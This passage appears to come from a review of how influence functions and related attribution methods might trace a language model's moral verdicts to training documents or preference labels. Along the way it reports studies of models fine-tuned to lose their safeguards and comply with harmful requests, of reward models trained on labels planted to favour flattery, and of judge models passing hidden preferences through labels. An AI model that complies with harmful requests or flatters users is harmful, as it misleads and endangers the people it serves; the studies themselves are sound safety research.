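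Another experiment by Grosse and colleagues suggests that a search for verdicts would miss some relevant documents. They wrote artificial training sentences about an invented country whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. Sentences that mentioned the office before the name had a strong influence on a query in the same order. Reversing the order reduced the influence to what the name alone would produce. For the question about gassing pigs, a document that describes the gas and then calls it wrong might therefore score high, while one that begins "It is wrong to gas pigs" might score low. This sensitivity to order could be a limit of influence functions rather than of how models learn.

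### Editing Wikipedia for animals

Researchers who search existing data can't control what the model has read. Brazilek and colleagues had a known set of documents to test, 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia articles by Pro-Animal Wikipedians. This loose group of volunteers adds sourced material about animal welfare to articles on fast-food chains, politicians and similar subjects. One of the study's authors belongs to the group.

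The first experiment compares sections of the same article, so that the fame of the company and the quality of the writing are roughly equal. Thirty-one articles had a section on animal welfare and another of similar length on something else, such as the company's history or store locations, which gave 36 pairs of sections. Brazilek and colleagues then wrote 80 queries about animal welfare, such as "What is Restaurant C's chicken welfare policy?" (the paper hides the names), and 90 about other matters, such as how many stores a supermarket has. They used TrackStar to rank all 72 sections for each of the 170 queries on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

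If the sections were ranked at random, half of the top five would be about animal welfare on average. For the animal-welfare queries the share was 68 percent, and animal-welfare sections made up a majority of the top five for 64 of the 80 queries. For the other queries the share was 52 percent, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The second experiment used MAGIC. The researchers combined 118 usable sections from all the edits with 118 random Wikipedia passages, then fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on the 236 documents. They repeated this with five random orderings of the data. In all five runs, the ten most influential documents for the animal-welfare queries were edits by the group. For the other queries, four to six of the top ten were edits by the group.

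In four of the five runs, the edits had a statistically significant advantage over the random passages on the unrelated queries too, although it was 6 to 30 times smaller than on animal welfare. Brazilek and colleagues' claim that the edits had no effect on the unrelated queries is therefore slightly too strong.

They also checked the MAGIC scores by leaving out subsets of the documents, five subsets per run. In all ten runs (five for each set of queries), the scores ranked the subsets in the right order. The paper reports a p-value below 10⁻²³ for this, which can't be right for a single run, because five items fall into the correct order by chance once in 120 tries. Ten perfect runs are still strong evidence that the scores predict how leaving out documents affects this small model.

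The third experiment needs no attribution method. The researchers trained one copy of the small model only on the 118 animal-welfare sections and another only on the 118 random passages, then measured each copy's perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

| Model | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on random passages |
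|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on animal-welfare sections | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Each model improved on its own kind of text and became slightly worse on the other. The abstract describes the animal-welfare text as held out from training, but in the methods section, each model trains on one set and then predicts both, and the section doesn't mention holding any text out. Some of the improvement from 11.9 to 8.4 may therefore come from memorizing sentences.

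### What the edits changed

These experiments support the document view in a way the search for science fiction could not. The researchers chose the training text themselves, so there is little doubt that it changed the fine-tuned models, though it is less clear what it changed in them.

The queries don't ask for moral verdicts. A question about a restaurant's chicken welfare policy, for example, has a factual answer that someone who sees nothing wrong with cages could give. The listed queries don't include answers, and some are only search phrases, such as a supermarket's name followed by "animal welfare". MAGIC traces the model's loss on the query itself, so a document could score high just by making the words "animal welfare" more predictable after a supermarket's name. The log-odds f from the pig example has no counterpart here. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how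 well models predict text, not what a chatbot says in conversation.

The ranking of the edits also suggests that the model was learning facts. The edits that repeatedly ranked in the top ten gave concrete details and dates. One described a promise to phase out eggs from battery cages and an animal-welfare group's complaint about slow progress. The least influential edits were mostly about politicians and briefly stated their positions, which are closer to moral verdicts than anything else in the set.

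Shared topic could explain most of the result. All 36 animal-welfare sections share a subject with all 80 animal-welfare queries, while the sections paired with them are about company history, finances or shops. Neither group had a general advantage on the other queries, which topic could also explain, because those queries covered many different subjects. A section on store locations, for example, matches a question about stores but is of little use for one about a sandwich menu.

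A better control would be text on animal welfare by other writers, as Brazilek and colleagues suggest. If an industry statement defending cages ranked as high as the group's edits, the ranking would reflect the subject and not the moral slant. Differences in vocabulary distorted Brazilek and Dunn's first results, which is a reason to expect some of this effect.

Another weakness of the TrackStar result is that the method can score text the model has never seen, and here it ranked only the 72 sections that the researchers supplied. The paper gives no dates for the edits, so some of them may be more recent than the training data of Llama 3.1 8B. A high score shows that a section would push the model in a direction relevant to the query, but not that it ever did so or that it would stand out among the hundreds of millions of passages in a real corpus. The fine-tuning experiments avoid this problem,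 but they used a much smaller model and very little text.

Brazilek and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the edits have already shaped the largest commercial models. They base this on an estimate of how much a larger training set dilutes the edits. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 15 times as much text as their small model, which they take to have been trained on 1 trillion. But developers give Wikipedia extra weight, perhaps threefold, and may go through it three times. Dividing 15 by 9 gives a dilution of about 1.7 times, and after further considerations they settle on two to five times.

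The calculation adjusts for extra weight and repetition in the large model but not in the small one, although the paper says that every known pretraining mixture favors Wikipedia. If the same adjustment is applied to both models, the factor is 15 again. A more serious problem is that the measured effects came from fine-tuning on sets in which the edits made up half or all of the documents, not from pretraining on 1 trillion tokens. If each of the 118 sections has 300 tokens and counts nine times, together they would make up about one part in 47 million of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Influence need not shrink in exact proportion to that share, but nothing in the experiments supports a figure as low as five.

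Another argument is that news reports, trade journals and press releases repeat the same facts and reinforce the Wikipedia edits. This repetition makes it more likely that a large model will contain information about a supermarket chain's broken promises, but less likely that Wikipedia is the reason. If dozens of other pages report the same broken promise, the Wikipedia section's leave-one-out effect, meaning the change in the model when that section is removed from the training data, would be close to zero.

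### Survey answers and harmful requests

An earlier study, *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova, 2024), examined something closer to moral opinions, but its results give less support to the document view. It used 237 fill-in-the-blank sentences based on the World Values Survey, which polls people in 57 countries on subjects from happiness and corruption to ethical norms. The multilingual model mT5 chose between two answers for each sentence in 13 languages, for instance whether it is important or unimportant to do interesting work. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on text from Wikipedia, news sites, the Bible or the Quran and tested it again. After 2,000 sentences of scripture, between 9 and 43 percent of the answers changed, depending on the languages involved, compared with 7 to 35 percent for Wikipedia and news. The religious texts therefore had only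 a slightly larger effect.

For each changed answer, Choenni and colleagues collected the 100 most influential training sentences with TRAK, an attribution method that, like TrackStar, works with compressed gradients. The scriptures came as parallel translations, so they could check whether the meaning of a verse had changed an answer. If it had, the verse's Korean version should rank high in the model trained on Korean and its Russian version in the model trained on Russian, whenever both models made the same change. Fewer than 5 percent of the top sentences matched. Within a single training language, the same sentences often ranked high regardless of the question's language, with an overlap of up to 62 percent for Russian. Choenni and colleagues suggest that the content of the fine-tuning text may not be the main reason for the shifts.

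That would make it harder to trace a moral judgment to what a document says. However, the analysis focused on the smallest version of mT5, which has 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues found that even at 810 million parameters, influential documents had little more than words in common with the text being traced, so the mT5 model may have been too small for influence to depend on meaning. TRAK may also have picked the wrong sentences.

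More recently, *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) used EK-FAC to find which fine-tuning documents influenced a model's answers to harmful political requests. The model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had lost its safeguards through fine-tuning on harmful examples. The 70 prompts were spread evenly over seven areas, including propaganda, surveillance and war crimes. One document, which explains how to start a conspiracy movement, was highly influential in all seven. Several other influential documents described ordinary crimes, and the highest-scoring documents tended to be lists.

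The model probably learned from a text about conspiracy theories to comply with harmful requests by listing steps, since such a text is unlikely to have taught it about both surveillance and war crimes. If so, the trace identifies a source of the model's compliance and reveals little about what the model would call right or wrong. About a fifth of the prompts in the full benchmark ask for opinions, including one on whether a government may censor data about an environmental disaster to prevent panic. Tracing those answers to training documents would come close to tracing moral judgments, but Pandey and colleagues report their findings for all the prompts together.

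### Explicit judgments of right and wrong

A search for later work found no study that uses influence scores to trace explicit verdicts of right or wrong to training documents. In the closest study, *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), Farid, Lin and colleagues asked the open model OLMo-2-32B whether actions in standard sets of moral test cases were permissible. They then ran 26,382 English replies through OLMoTrace, a tool that finds strings of words in a model's reply that also occur in its training data. OLMoTrace does not estimate influence, and Farid and colleagues state that a match does not show that a document caused a judgment.

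More than 90 percent of the matched documents came from a general web crawl. The most frequent sources included a textbook chapter on ethics in management, an online debate about utilitarianism and the blog of a Christian pastor. Only about 3 percent of the words in the replies belonged to matched strings, and the share was the same for correct and incorrect judgments. Farid and colleagues infer that the model abstracts from many sources rather than reproducing memorized judgments. Grosse's team reached a similar conclusion about the assistant's goals.

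Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers capped the tool's match density at 0.05, which seems to rule out a high overlap. They also report that only about 1 percent of the matched words were in the stated decision, while 86 percent were in the reasoning before it. But the instructions told the model to give its decision as a number, such as 1 for ethical and 0 for unethical, so the decision contained almost nothing to match.

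Of the documents matched to the replies, 96.4 percent came from pretraining and 2.8 percent from post-training. These shares are weak evidence of which stage determined the verdicts, because the pretraining data is larger and offers many more chances of a match, and because preference labels can change a verdict without supplying any of its words.

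## The case that moral verdicts can be traced to preference labels

Tracing a verdict to preference labels looks easier than tracing it to documents, partly because there are far fewer labels. A recipe like Olmo 3's uses 150,000 preference pairs, compared with more than a billion pretraining documents. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) compressed the gradient of each pair to 256 kilobytes. An index of 100,000 pairs therefore takes about 26 gigabytes, compared with the 87 terabytes that Chang and colleagues needed for their corpus. The compression took 11.1 hours, and computing the influences then took 92 seconds. A search can therefore score every label without a text filter that might discard the relevant ones.

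A preference label also records a judgment. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset in which a user asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a convenience store. In the chosen reply, the assistant claims to know nothing about stealing. In the rejected one, it recommends night because the security cameras are easier to avoid then. The label compares two replies and is not a verdict on theft, but it is closer to one than most web pages are.

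Preference labels also make retraining tests easier to interpret. Removing a document removes its subject and vocabulary along with its opinion, which made it hard to tell what the model had learned from the Wikipedia edits. With a preference pair, researchers can swap the chosen and rejected replies without changing the text. If training on the original label shifts the model's verdict on gassing pigs one way and training on the swapped label shifts it the other way, the cause is the judgment in the label rather than the topic. Olmo 3's ranking of values also changed considerably during preference training, which is consistent with labels influencing its verdicts.

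### How one label moves a model

DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gives the shortest path from a label to a verdict. Let x be the prompt, y_w the chosen reply and y_l the rejected one. DPO compares the model's current probability for a reply, π(y | x), with the probability π_ref(y | x) that the model gave it before preference training. This comparison defines an implicit reward:

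r̂(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The constant β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The margin m = r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) measures how far the model has moved towards the chosen reply, relative to the rejected one. The loss for the pair is −log σ(m), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and its gradient is

∇L = −β σ(−m) [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]

Training moves against this gradient, so it makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected reply less likely. The factor σ(−m) weights the pair, giving more weight to labels the model has not yet learned. If the implicit reward ranks the two replies as equal, m is 0 and the weight is 0.5. If it ranks them correctly by a margin of 2, the weight falls to 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. If it ranks them wrongly by the same margin, the weight is 0.88.

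The reward measures only change, so every pair starts with a margin of 0, even when the model already strongly favors the chosen reply. With β = 0.1, a common setting, a margin of 2 means that the odds of the chosen reply over the rejected one have risen by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Small changes per token can produce this factor. If both replies have 100 tokens, it is enough for each token of the chosen reply to become about 10 percent more likely and each token of the rejected reply about 10 percent less likely.

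Putting the gradient into the influence formula gives the label's estimated effect on the verdict f:

df/dε = β σ(−m) ∇fᵀH⁻¹ [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives the influence function for a DPO pair in this way and tests it on models with about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. The formula suits moral verdicts because f is also a difference between the log probabilities of two answers, so a preference pair can match a verdict more directly than any document can. If an annotator had chosen "wrong" over "not wrong" as the answer to the question about the pigs, the bracket would be exactly ∇f, and with positive curvature the influence would have to be positive.

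Because a pair's weight falls as the model learns it, a method that uses only the finished model's gradients can also rank labels that changed the model little above labels that changed it most. A pair that the model learned early may have a weight of 0.12 by the end of training, about a quarter of its starting weight, while a pair that the model never learned keeps a weight of 0.5 or more.

### From label to reward model to policy

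In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the labels affect the language model only through a reward model, which is trained on them to give each reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The loss for a pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which falls as the score of the chosen reply y_w rises relative to that of the rejected reply y_l. The language model, now called the policy, then writes replies to a set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. These steps repeat with the updated policy.

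A label about slaughter can change the policy's verdict only indirectly, by changing the reward model's scores for replies that the policy happens to generate. Those scores may not reflect the label accurately, either. The reward model that Li and colleagues used matched the annotators' choices on only 69 percent of the pairs held out from its training.

In theory, the last part of the path is simple. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best possible policy gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Taking the log ratio of two answers gives

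f after training = f before training + [r("wrong") − r("not wrong")]/β

With β = 0.05, a reward gap of 0.1 between the two answers would raise f by 2. An attribution method could therefore estimate a label's effect on the reward gap and divide by β to get its effect on the verdict. But real training runs stop before they reach this optimum, and the result depends on which replies the policy generates during training.

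Existing methods cover separate parts of the path from preference labels to moral verdicts. The reward model is trained on a fixed set of labels, so influence functions apply to it as they do to any supervised training. The reinforcement learning that follows is harder to trace, because each reply changes the policy, which changes the replies that come next. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by scoring the replies within a single round of PPO. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) also uses gradient-based attribution for PPO training of language models.

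*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracks a training sample's influence over several rounds, separating its effect on later updates from its effect on what the policy does next. In two simulated robot tasks, the rank correlation between its scores and the results of retraining was 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method based on gradient similarity. When the researchers used the scores to drop harmful samples while training a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic, training was more than three times as fast. But a correlation of about 0.2 is too weak to establish that a particular reply caused a particular behavior.

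An attribution method can also score well without tracing the behavior in question. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, rewarded a small language model for answering one nonsense word with another, then searched for the replies that had earned the extra reward. Ranking training steps by gradient size, without reference to the behavior, found those replies at 4.2 to 4.5 times the chance rate. This matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs.

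These methods all start with a reply that already has a score, and attribution for labels stops at the reward model, so none of them connects a human label to the final policy's verdict.

### Verdicts on 983 wrong acts

Li and colleagues come closest to testing the label view on explicit moral verdicts. They trained three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B on about 100,000 comparisons from the HH dataset. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies, then trained one copy of each fine-tuned model with PPO and another with DPO.

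The moral test used 983 short descriptions of acts that the ETHICS benchmark labels as wrong. In one published prompt, the narrator squints at another student's paper during an exam. The prompt asks whether the action is morally wrong and ends with "Between Yes and No, I choose". The researchers counted how often the model answered "No" and so missed a wrong act.

Before any fine-tuning, the four models missed 56.8 percent of the wrong acts on average. The rate fell to 38.3 percent after PPO (about 180 fewer missed acts per model) and 40.3 percent after DPO (about 160 fewer). Supervised fine-tuning produced part of this improvement, and preference training added to it.

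The design has a serious gap because every test case was a wrong act, so a model that answered "Yes" to everything would score perfectly. A general drift towards "Yes" would lower the rate of missed wrongs even if the model had learned nothing about morality. The same models drifted this way when Li and colleagues asked them, with the same closing words, whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about demographic groups. Agreement rose from below 40 percent to above 80 percent. On the wrong acts, "Yes" answers rose only from 43 percent to about 60 percent, so a much smaller drift than the one on stereotypes could account for the whole improvement.

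There are reasons to doubt that a drift towards "Yes" explains the improvement. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned to agree with users, but a question about an exam contains no opinion to agree with. Most of the increase in stereotyped answers also came from supervised fine-tuning, while the rate of missed wrongs kept falling during PPO and DPO. Testing the models on permissible acts would settle the question. If they also called more of those acts wrong, the improvement would be at least partly a drift towards "Yes". Subtracting the average f for permissible acts from the average f for wrong ones would cancel any drift that affects both equally.

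The before-and-after comparison shows that training on this dataset changed the models' answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Supervised fine-tuning uses the chosen replies as ordinary text and ignores the rejected ones, so its share of the improvement could come from imitating conversations. The researchers didn't train a model on reversed or random labels, which would have shown whether the annotators' choices mattered.

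### Scoring the labels

Li and colleagues then estimated how much the HH data contributed to the changes, using a version of DataInf. DataInf is meant for LoRA adapters, so they first converted each fully trained model to that form by keeping a rank-4 approximation of the change in every layer. The queries were pairs of answers that the model gave before and after a training step. For each step, the researchers averaged the influence of all the training pairs, divided by the largest absolute influence and set the sign so that a positive number supports the observed change. The results for moral verdicts were:

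| Training step | Model that the score describes | Pythia-6.9B | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Language model | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| PPO | Reward model | 0.065 | 0.046 |
| DPO | Language model | 0.077 | 0.102 |

All six scores are positive, which is consistent with the fall in missed wrongs. But they don't show that DPO labels contributed twice as much as supervised fine-tuning in Llama-7B, because dividing by the largest influence removes the scale. If one unusual pair had twice the influence, the score for the whole step would fall by almost half, even though the other pairs' effects hadn't changed. The PPO scores also describe the reward model's preference for the later answers, not the policy that gave them.

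The average is an odd measure of contribution because, as with the five ratings, the influences of all the training examples add up to zero at the minimum of the training loss. A model trained to that point would score zero no matter how much the labels had changed its verdicts. A positive score mainly means that training stopped earlier and that more of the same data would push the answers further in the same direction.

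Li and colleagues take the agreement between the scores and the benchmark results as support for their method. Toxicity hardly changed, for example, and its scores are close to zero. But truthfulness clearly got worse, and two of its six scores for these models are slightly negative. The researchers explain that small or negative averages typically occur when a few training pairs have most of the influence. This may be true, but then almost any score would be consistent with almost any benchmark result.

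The scores for individual pairs are easier to interpret. In one pair, a user asks how to steal an identity, and the chosen reply recommends malware. As expected, this pair had negative scores for moral verdicts. However, the researchers picked it because it looked harmful, and they didn't retrain the model without it. The example shows that the method's scores can match a human reader's judgment in an obvious case.

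### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues provide better evidence that influence functions can find particular labels. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on 15,000 HH comparisons after deliberately reversing some of the labels. In one experiment, they reversed 6.56 percent of the labels (about 980) to favor longer replies. In another, they reversed 4.17 percent (about 630) to favor flattering or overly agreeable replies.

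The researchers then estimated each label's influence on the reward model's loss on a set of good comparisons, such as pairs in which the helpful reply was also the short one. A reversed label should increase that loss. They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen reversed label ranks above a randomly chosen untouched one, which would be 0.5 with guessing. This probability was 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods.

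The method also found mistaken labels that nobody had planted. Human reviewers examined the 100 labels in the original data that scored as most harmful on the length test and judged 47 of them to be mistaken, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. But they thought 38 of the flagged labels were correct, so a high score is a reason to check a label but doesn't prove it wrong.

Min and colleagues also reversed the labels that the method had identified as harmful and retrained the reward model. Reversing even a small number of them improved the model's accuracy on the good comparisons, which shows that the identified labels, as a group, affected the reward model.

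The same procedure could test moral verdicts. Researchers would assemble pairs of replies in which one condemns the gassing of pigs and the other excuses it, find the labels that most influence the reward gap, reverse them and train again. The results would depend heavily on the test pairs. When Min and colleagues took theirs from a different dataset, the success measure fell to 0.62. Recognizing a moral leaning may also be more like recognizing flattery, the harder of the two tasks, than like recognizing length.

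### What the reward model brings with it

Even a perfect trace from a moral verdict to preference labels could miss part of the verdict's source, because a reward model starts as a language model that already has biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used several phrasings of a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and ranked every word by the reward it received as an answer. Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did, and words about authority and fairness lower.

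To test whether the labels were responsible, the researchers trained reward models on both base models, Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. They tracked words about personal achievement, which Llama favored, and words about relationships, which Gemma favored. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but never closed. Roughly 100,000 or more comparisons largely removed it, but a similar gap between these models and ones based on Qwen remained.

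The narrowing supports the label view because the labels changed what the models valued. But identical labels also produced different values, so the labels alone can't explain a verdict. A label's influence score measures its effect on a particular model. If the model would have condemned the gas before preference training, the search may find labels that strengthened the verdict but not its source.

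### Labels from AI judges

Rafailov and colleagues describe an approach in which the annotator is a language model that compares the replies, and people supply only a written rubric. The rubric can be a constitution, which is a list of principles for the model's behavior. This might make a moral verdict easier to trace, because someone could look up the principle behind a label. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the labels can also carry preferences that appear neither in the replies nor in any rule about their quality.

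Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a model continue lists of numbers. A second copy, instructed to love a certain animal, such as cats, acted as the judge. Out of five continuations, the researchers chose the one whose probability rose most under these instructions, compared with neutral ones, and rejected the one whose probability rose least or fell most. Training on such pairs made the first model more likely to name cats as its favorite animal, while swapping the chosen and rejected lists made it less likely to do so. The effect was weaker for pandas, and some comparisons between animals were inconsistent.

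*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that a judge model's scores alone could pass on its favorite animal to the model being trained. The effect was statistically reliable in 17 of 48 settings, but the shifts were small, and the researchers detected none when the two models came from different families. They report that a judge's preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers can spread in the same way.

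Neither study measured moral verdicts. But if a judge's moral leanings can spread this way, the preference labels that led to a verdict on the pigs might be comparisons between lists of numbers. An attribution method could identify those labels correctly, and anyone who read them would still assume the method had failed.

### The annotator's reason

A rubric at least records a reason that somebody intended the judge to apply, but the HH labels record only which reply the annotator preferred. In another experiment, Min and colleagues tested how much of the missing information they could recover. They simulated two labelers, Alice and Bob, who rated replies on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but weighted these criteria differently. Each label recorded only which reply had the higher weighted total.

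Alice, the expert, labeled 432 pairs, and Bob labeled 8,218. The researchers used influence functions to identify which of Bob's labels helped or hurt a reward model's predictions of Alice's choices, then adjusted the weight Bob gave each criterion accordingly. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percent. Researchers can therefore learn something about the criteria behind a large set of labels. But the adjustment required a separate rating of the replies in Bob's pairs on each criterion, which a plain preference dataset doesn't include. The researchers also assumed that the relevant criteria were known in advance.

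A single label is much weaker evidence of why the annotator chose a reply. The DPO loss depends only on the prompt, the two replies and the choice, so a label from an annotator who cares about the pigs has the same gradient, and the same influence on the verdict, as the same label from an annotator who only likes short answers. Telling them apart would require their choices on other pairs, such as a long reply that condemns the gas and a short one that excuses it.

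## The case that influence scores do not reliably identify sources

An influence search might return a science-fiction story or a preference pair as the source of a reply. This result is informative only if high scores go to the data that shaped the model. Sceptics doubt that they do, because the influence formula relies on assumptions that do not hold for neural networks, and because other data scored higher than the known source in several experiments.

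### Assumptions that neural networks break

The influence formula assumes that the model is at the only minimum of its training loss and that the Hessian is invertible. Large networks usually meet neither condition.

When the training loss has more than one minimum, the effect of deleting an example can depend on where retraining starts. Suppose a model has two parameters, its verdict on pigs and its verdict on fish, which both start at 0. It trains on a rating of 0.9 for pigs and 0.4 for fish, and fits both exactly. If the pig rating is deleted and the model trains again from scratch, the pig parameter stays at 0, because the fish rating does not affect it. If training instead continues from the finished model, the pig parameter stays at 0.9 for the same reason. Both results minimize the remaining loss, so the deletion lowers the pig verdict by either 0.9 or nothing. The influence function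 gives zero for the pig rating, because the loss on an example has zero gradient when the model fits it exactly.

If training stops while the loss could still fall, a second run without one document changes the model partly because it trains for longer. The curvature can also be zero or negative, and the usual remedies, damping and the Gauss-Newton Hessian, change what the result estimates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, concludes that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

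### Early tests against retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining in image classifiers and other small networks. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For a tiny network that classified flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. For handwritten digits, it was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 in one with 44,000 and 0.22 in the much deeper ResNet-50. These figures are for the test image with the highest loss, and other test images often gave worse results.

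The largest test used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training pictures. For two randomly chosen test pictures, the correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was below 0.15. But the retraining results were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes over the data without deleting anything, the loss on one test picture fell by 0.679, and a change of that size can hide the effect of deleting one picture. The low correlation therefore doesn't show how much of the error came from the influence estimates. Basu and colleagues suggested testing groups of examples instead.

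### What the scores estimate instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

1. **Warm-start gap.** The formula describes a model that continues from its trained parameters, while the leave-one-out test starts again from the beginning.
2. **Proximity gap.** Damping works like a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
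3. **Non-convergence gap.** Retraining a model that stopped early includes the effect of extra training.
4. **Linearization error.** The formula follows a tangent where the true response is a curve.
5. **Solver error.** The product with the inverse Hessian is only approximate.

The three gaps accounted for most of the mismatch in every task, from predicting the strength of concrete to a small language model, where non-convergence contributed most. Bae and colleagues don't regard these gaps as errors. In their view, influence functions estimate a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With the sign convention used so far for ε, it is

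θ(ε) = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ stands for the parameters at which training stopped, and setting ε to −1/n removes the example z. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's output yᵢ on training example i has moved from its earlier output yᵢˢ:

Dᵢ = L(yᵢ) − L(yᵢˢ) − ∇L(yᵢˢ)ᵀ(yᵢ − yᵢˢ)

This is the loss at the new output minus the value given by the tangent at the old output. It is zero when the output hasn't changed. The first term of the PBRF therefore keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were, the middle term raises the loss on z, and the last term keeps the parameters close to θˢ. When ε is zero, the parameters stay at θˢ, even if training stopped early.

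Suppose training on the five ratings from the first section stopped at θ = 0.50 instead of reaching their mean of 0.70. Without damping, removing the dissenter's rating of 0.2 moves the PBRF to 0.575, a change of +0.075. The influence function estimates +0.06, which is slightly too low because it uses a linear approximation. Training to the end without that rating would give 0.825, a change of +0.325, but +0.20 of this would have happened anyway if training on all five ratings had continued.

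Bae and colleagues tested five networks on handwritten digits, deleting one random training image at a time. They compared the influence estimates with three ways of measuring the change in test loss:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training of the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
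| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These are Spearman correlations over only 20 deletions per network, so the individual values are rough, but the estimates clearly had almost no relation to retraining from scratch and usually a strong one to the PBRF. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for the PBRF rather than an approximation of the older quantity.

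This defends the mathematics, but much of the sceptics' point about sources still holds. Someone who asks where a verdict on gassing pigs came from usually wants to know whether the model would still condemn the gas if it had never been trained on the veterinary report. The PBRF describes how the finished model's verdict would shift if someone trained the model slightly against the report while holding its other predictions in place. In the model of pigs and fish, the verdict falls by 0.9 when the report is left out of training, but doesn't change under the PBRF. A high score can still help researchers find mislabeled or unusual examples, as Bae and colleagues point out, but it isn't by itself evidence of what the model would have been like without the example.

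### Random seeds and word order

A random seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Two models that differ only in their seed can reach different minima, and the same document can then affect them differently. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that influence scores are sensitive to the seed, but limited resources restricted them to one seed for each of their own training sets. A ranking from a single model may therefore reflect that particular training run rather than the data's usual effect.

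Influence scores also depend on word order, as Grosse and colleagues found when they reversed sentences about an invented president. Retraining a model with only the reversed sentences would determine whether it learns little from them or the scores fail to identify a source.

### Harmful replies and unrelated sources

Researchers have since tested influence functions on language models by adding training data whose effects they could check. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024; a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied preference training) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. The models then complied with about 90 percent of new harmful requests, compared with less than 0.5 percent after training on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples as a group had clearly caused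 the change.

The researchers then used several methods to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on a harmful reply. For Llama-2-7B, the top-ranked example was harmful in the following percentages of cases:

| Harmful share of the data | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 25% | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
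| 8% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |

LiSSA is an older, iterative way of estimating the product with the inverse Hessian. Representation similarity compares the model's internal states as it reads the two texts and doesn't estimate influence. In the last row, none of the influence methods beat choosing an example at random, which would succeed about 8 percent of the time. On Mistral-7B they reached 10 to 21 percent. For a reply that explained how to commit insider trading, DataInf ranked a text about recycling paper first, while representation similarity found instructions for identity theft.

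The results on other tasks were mixed. On Llama-2-7B, the influence methods matched a sentence to training sentences with the same emotion 27 to 33 percent of the time, compared with 88.5 percent for representation similarity. All the methods scored at least 98 percent on simple arithmetic problems.

Li and colleagues argue that the failures arise partly because the damped inverse Hessian is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which would reduce the methods to comparing gradients. The nearly identical results for LiSSA and gradient similarity fit this explanation, but the general argument holds only when the curvature is small compared with the damping. With a curvature of 1 and damping of 0.1, the correct multiplier is 0.91, while their approximation gives 10. They also found that the scores were unstable during fine-tuning, which is consistent with the concern about convergence.

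Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, although only the harmful fine-tuning made the model dangerous. The remaining argument against influence scores relies on this result. But the influence formula uses the direction of the movement as well as its size, so equal distances don't count against it.

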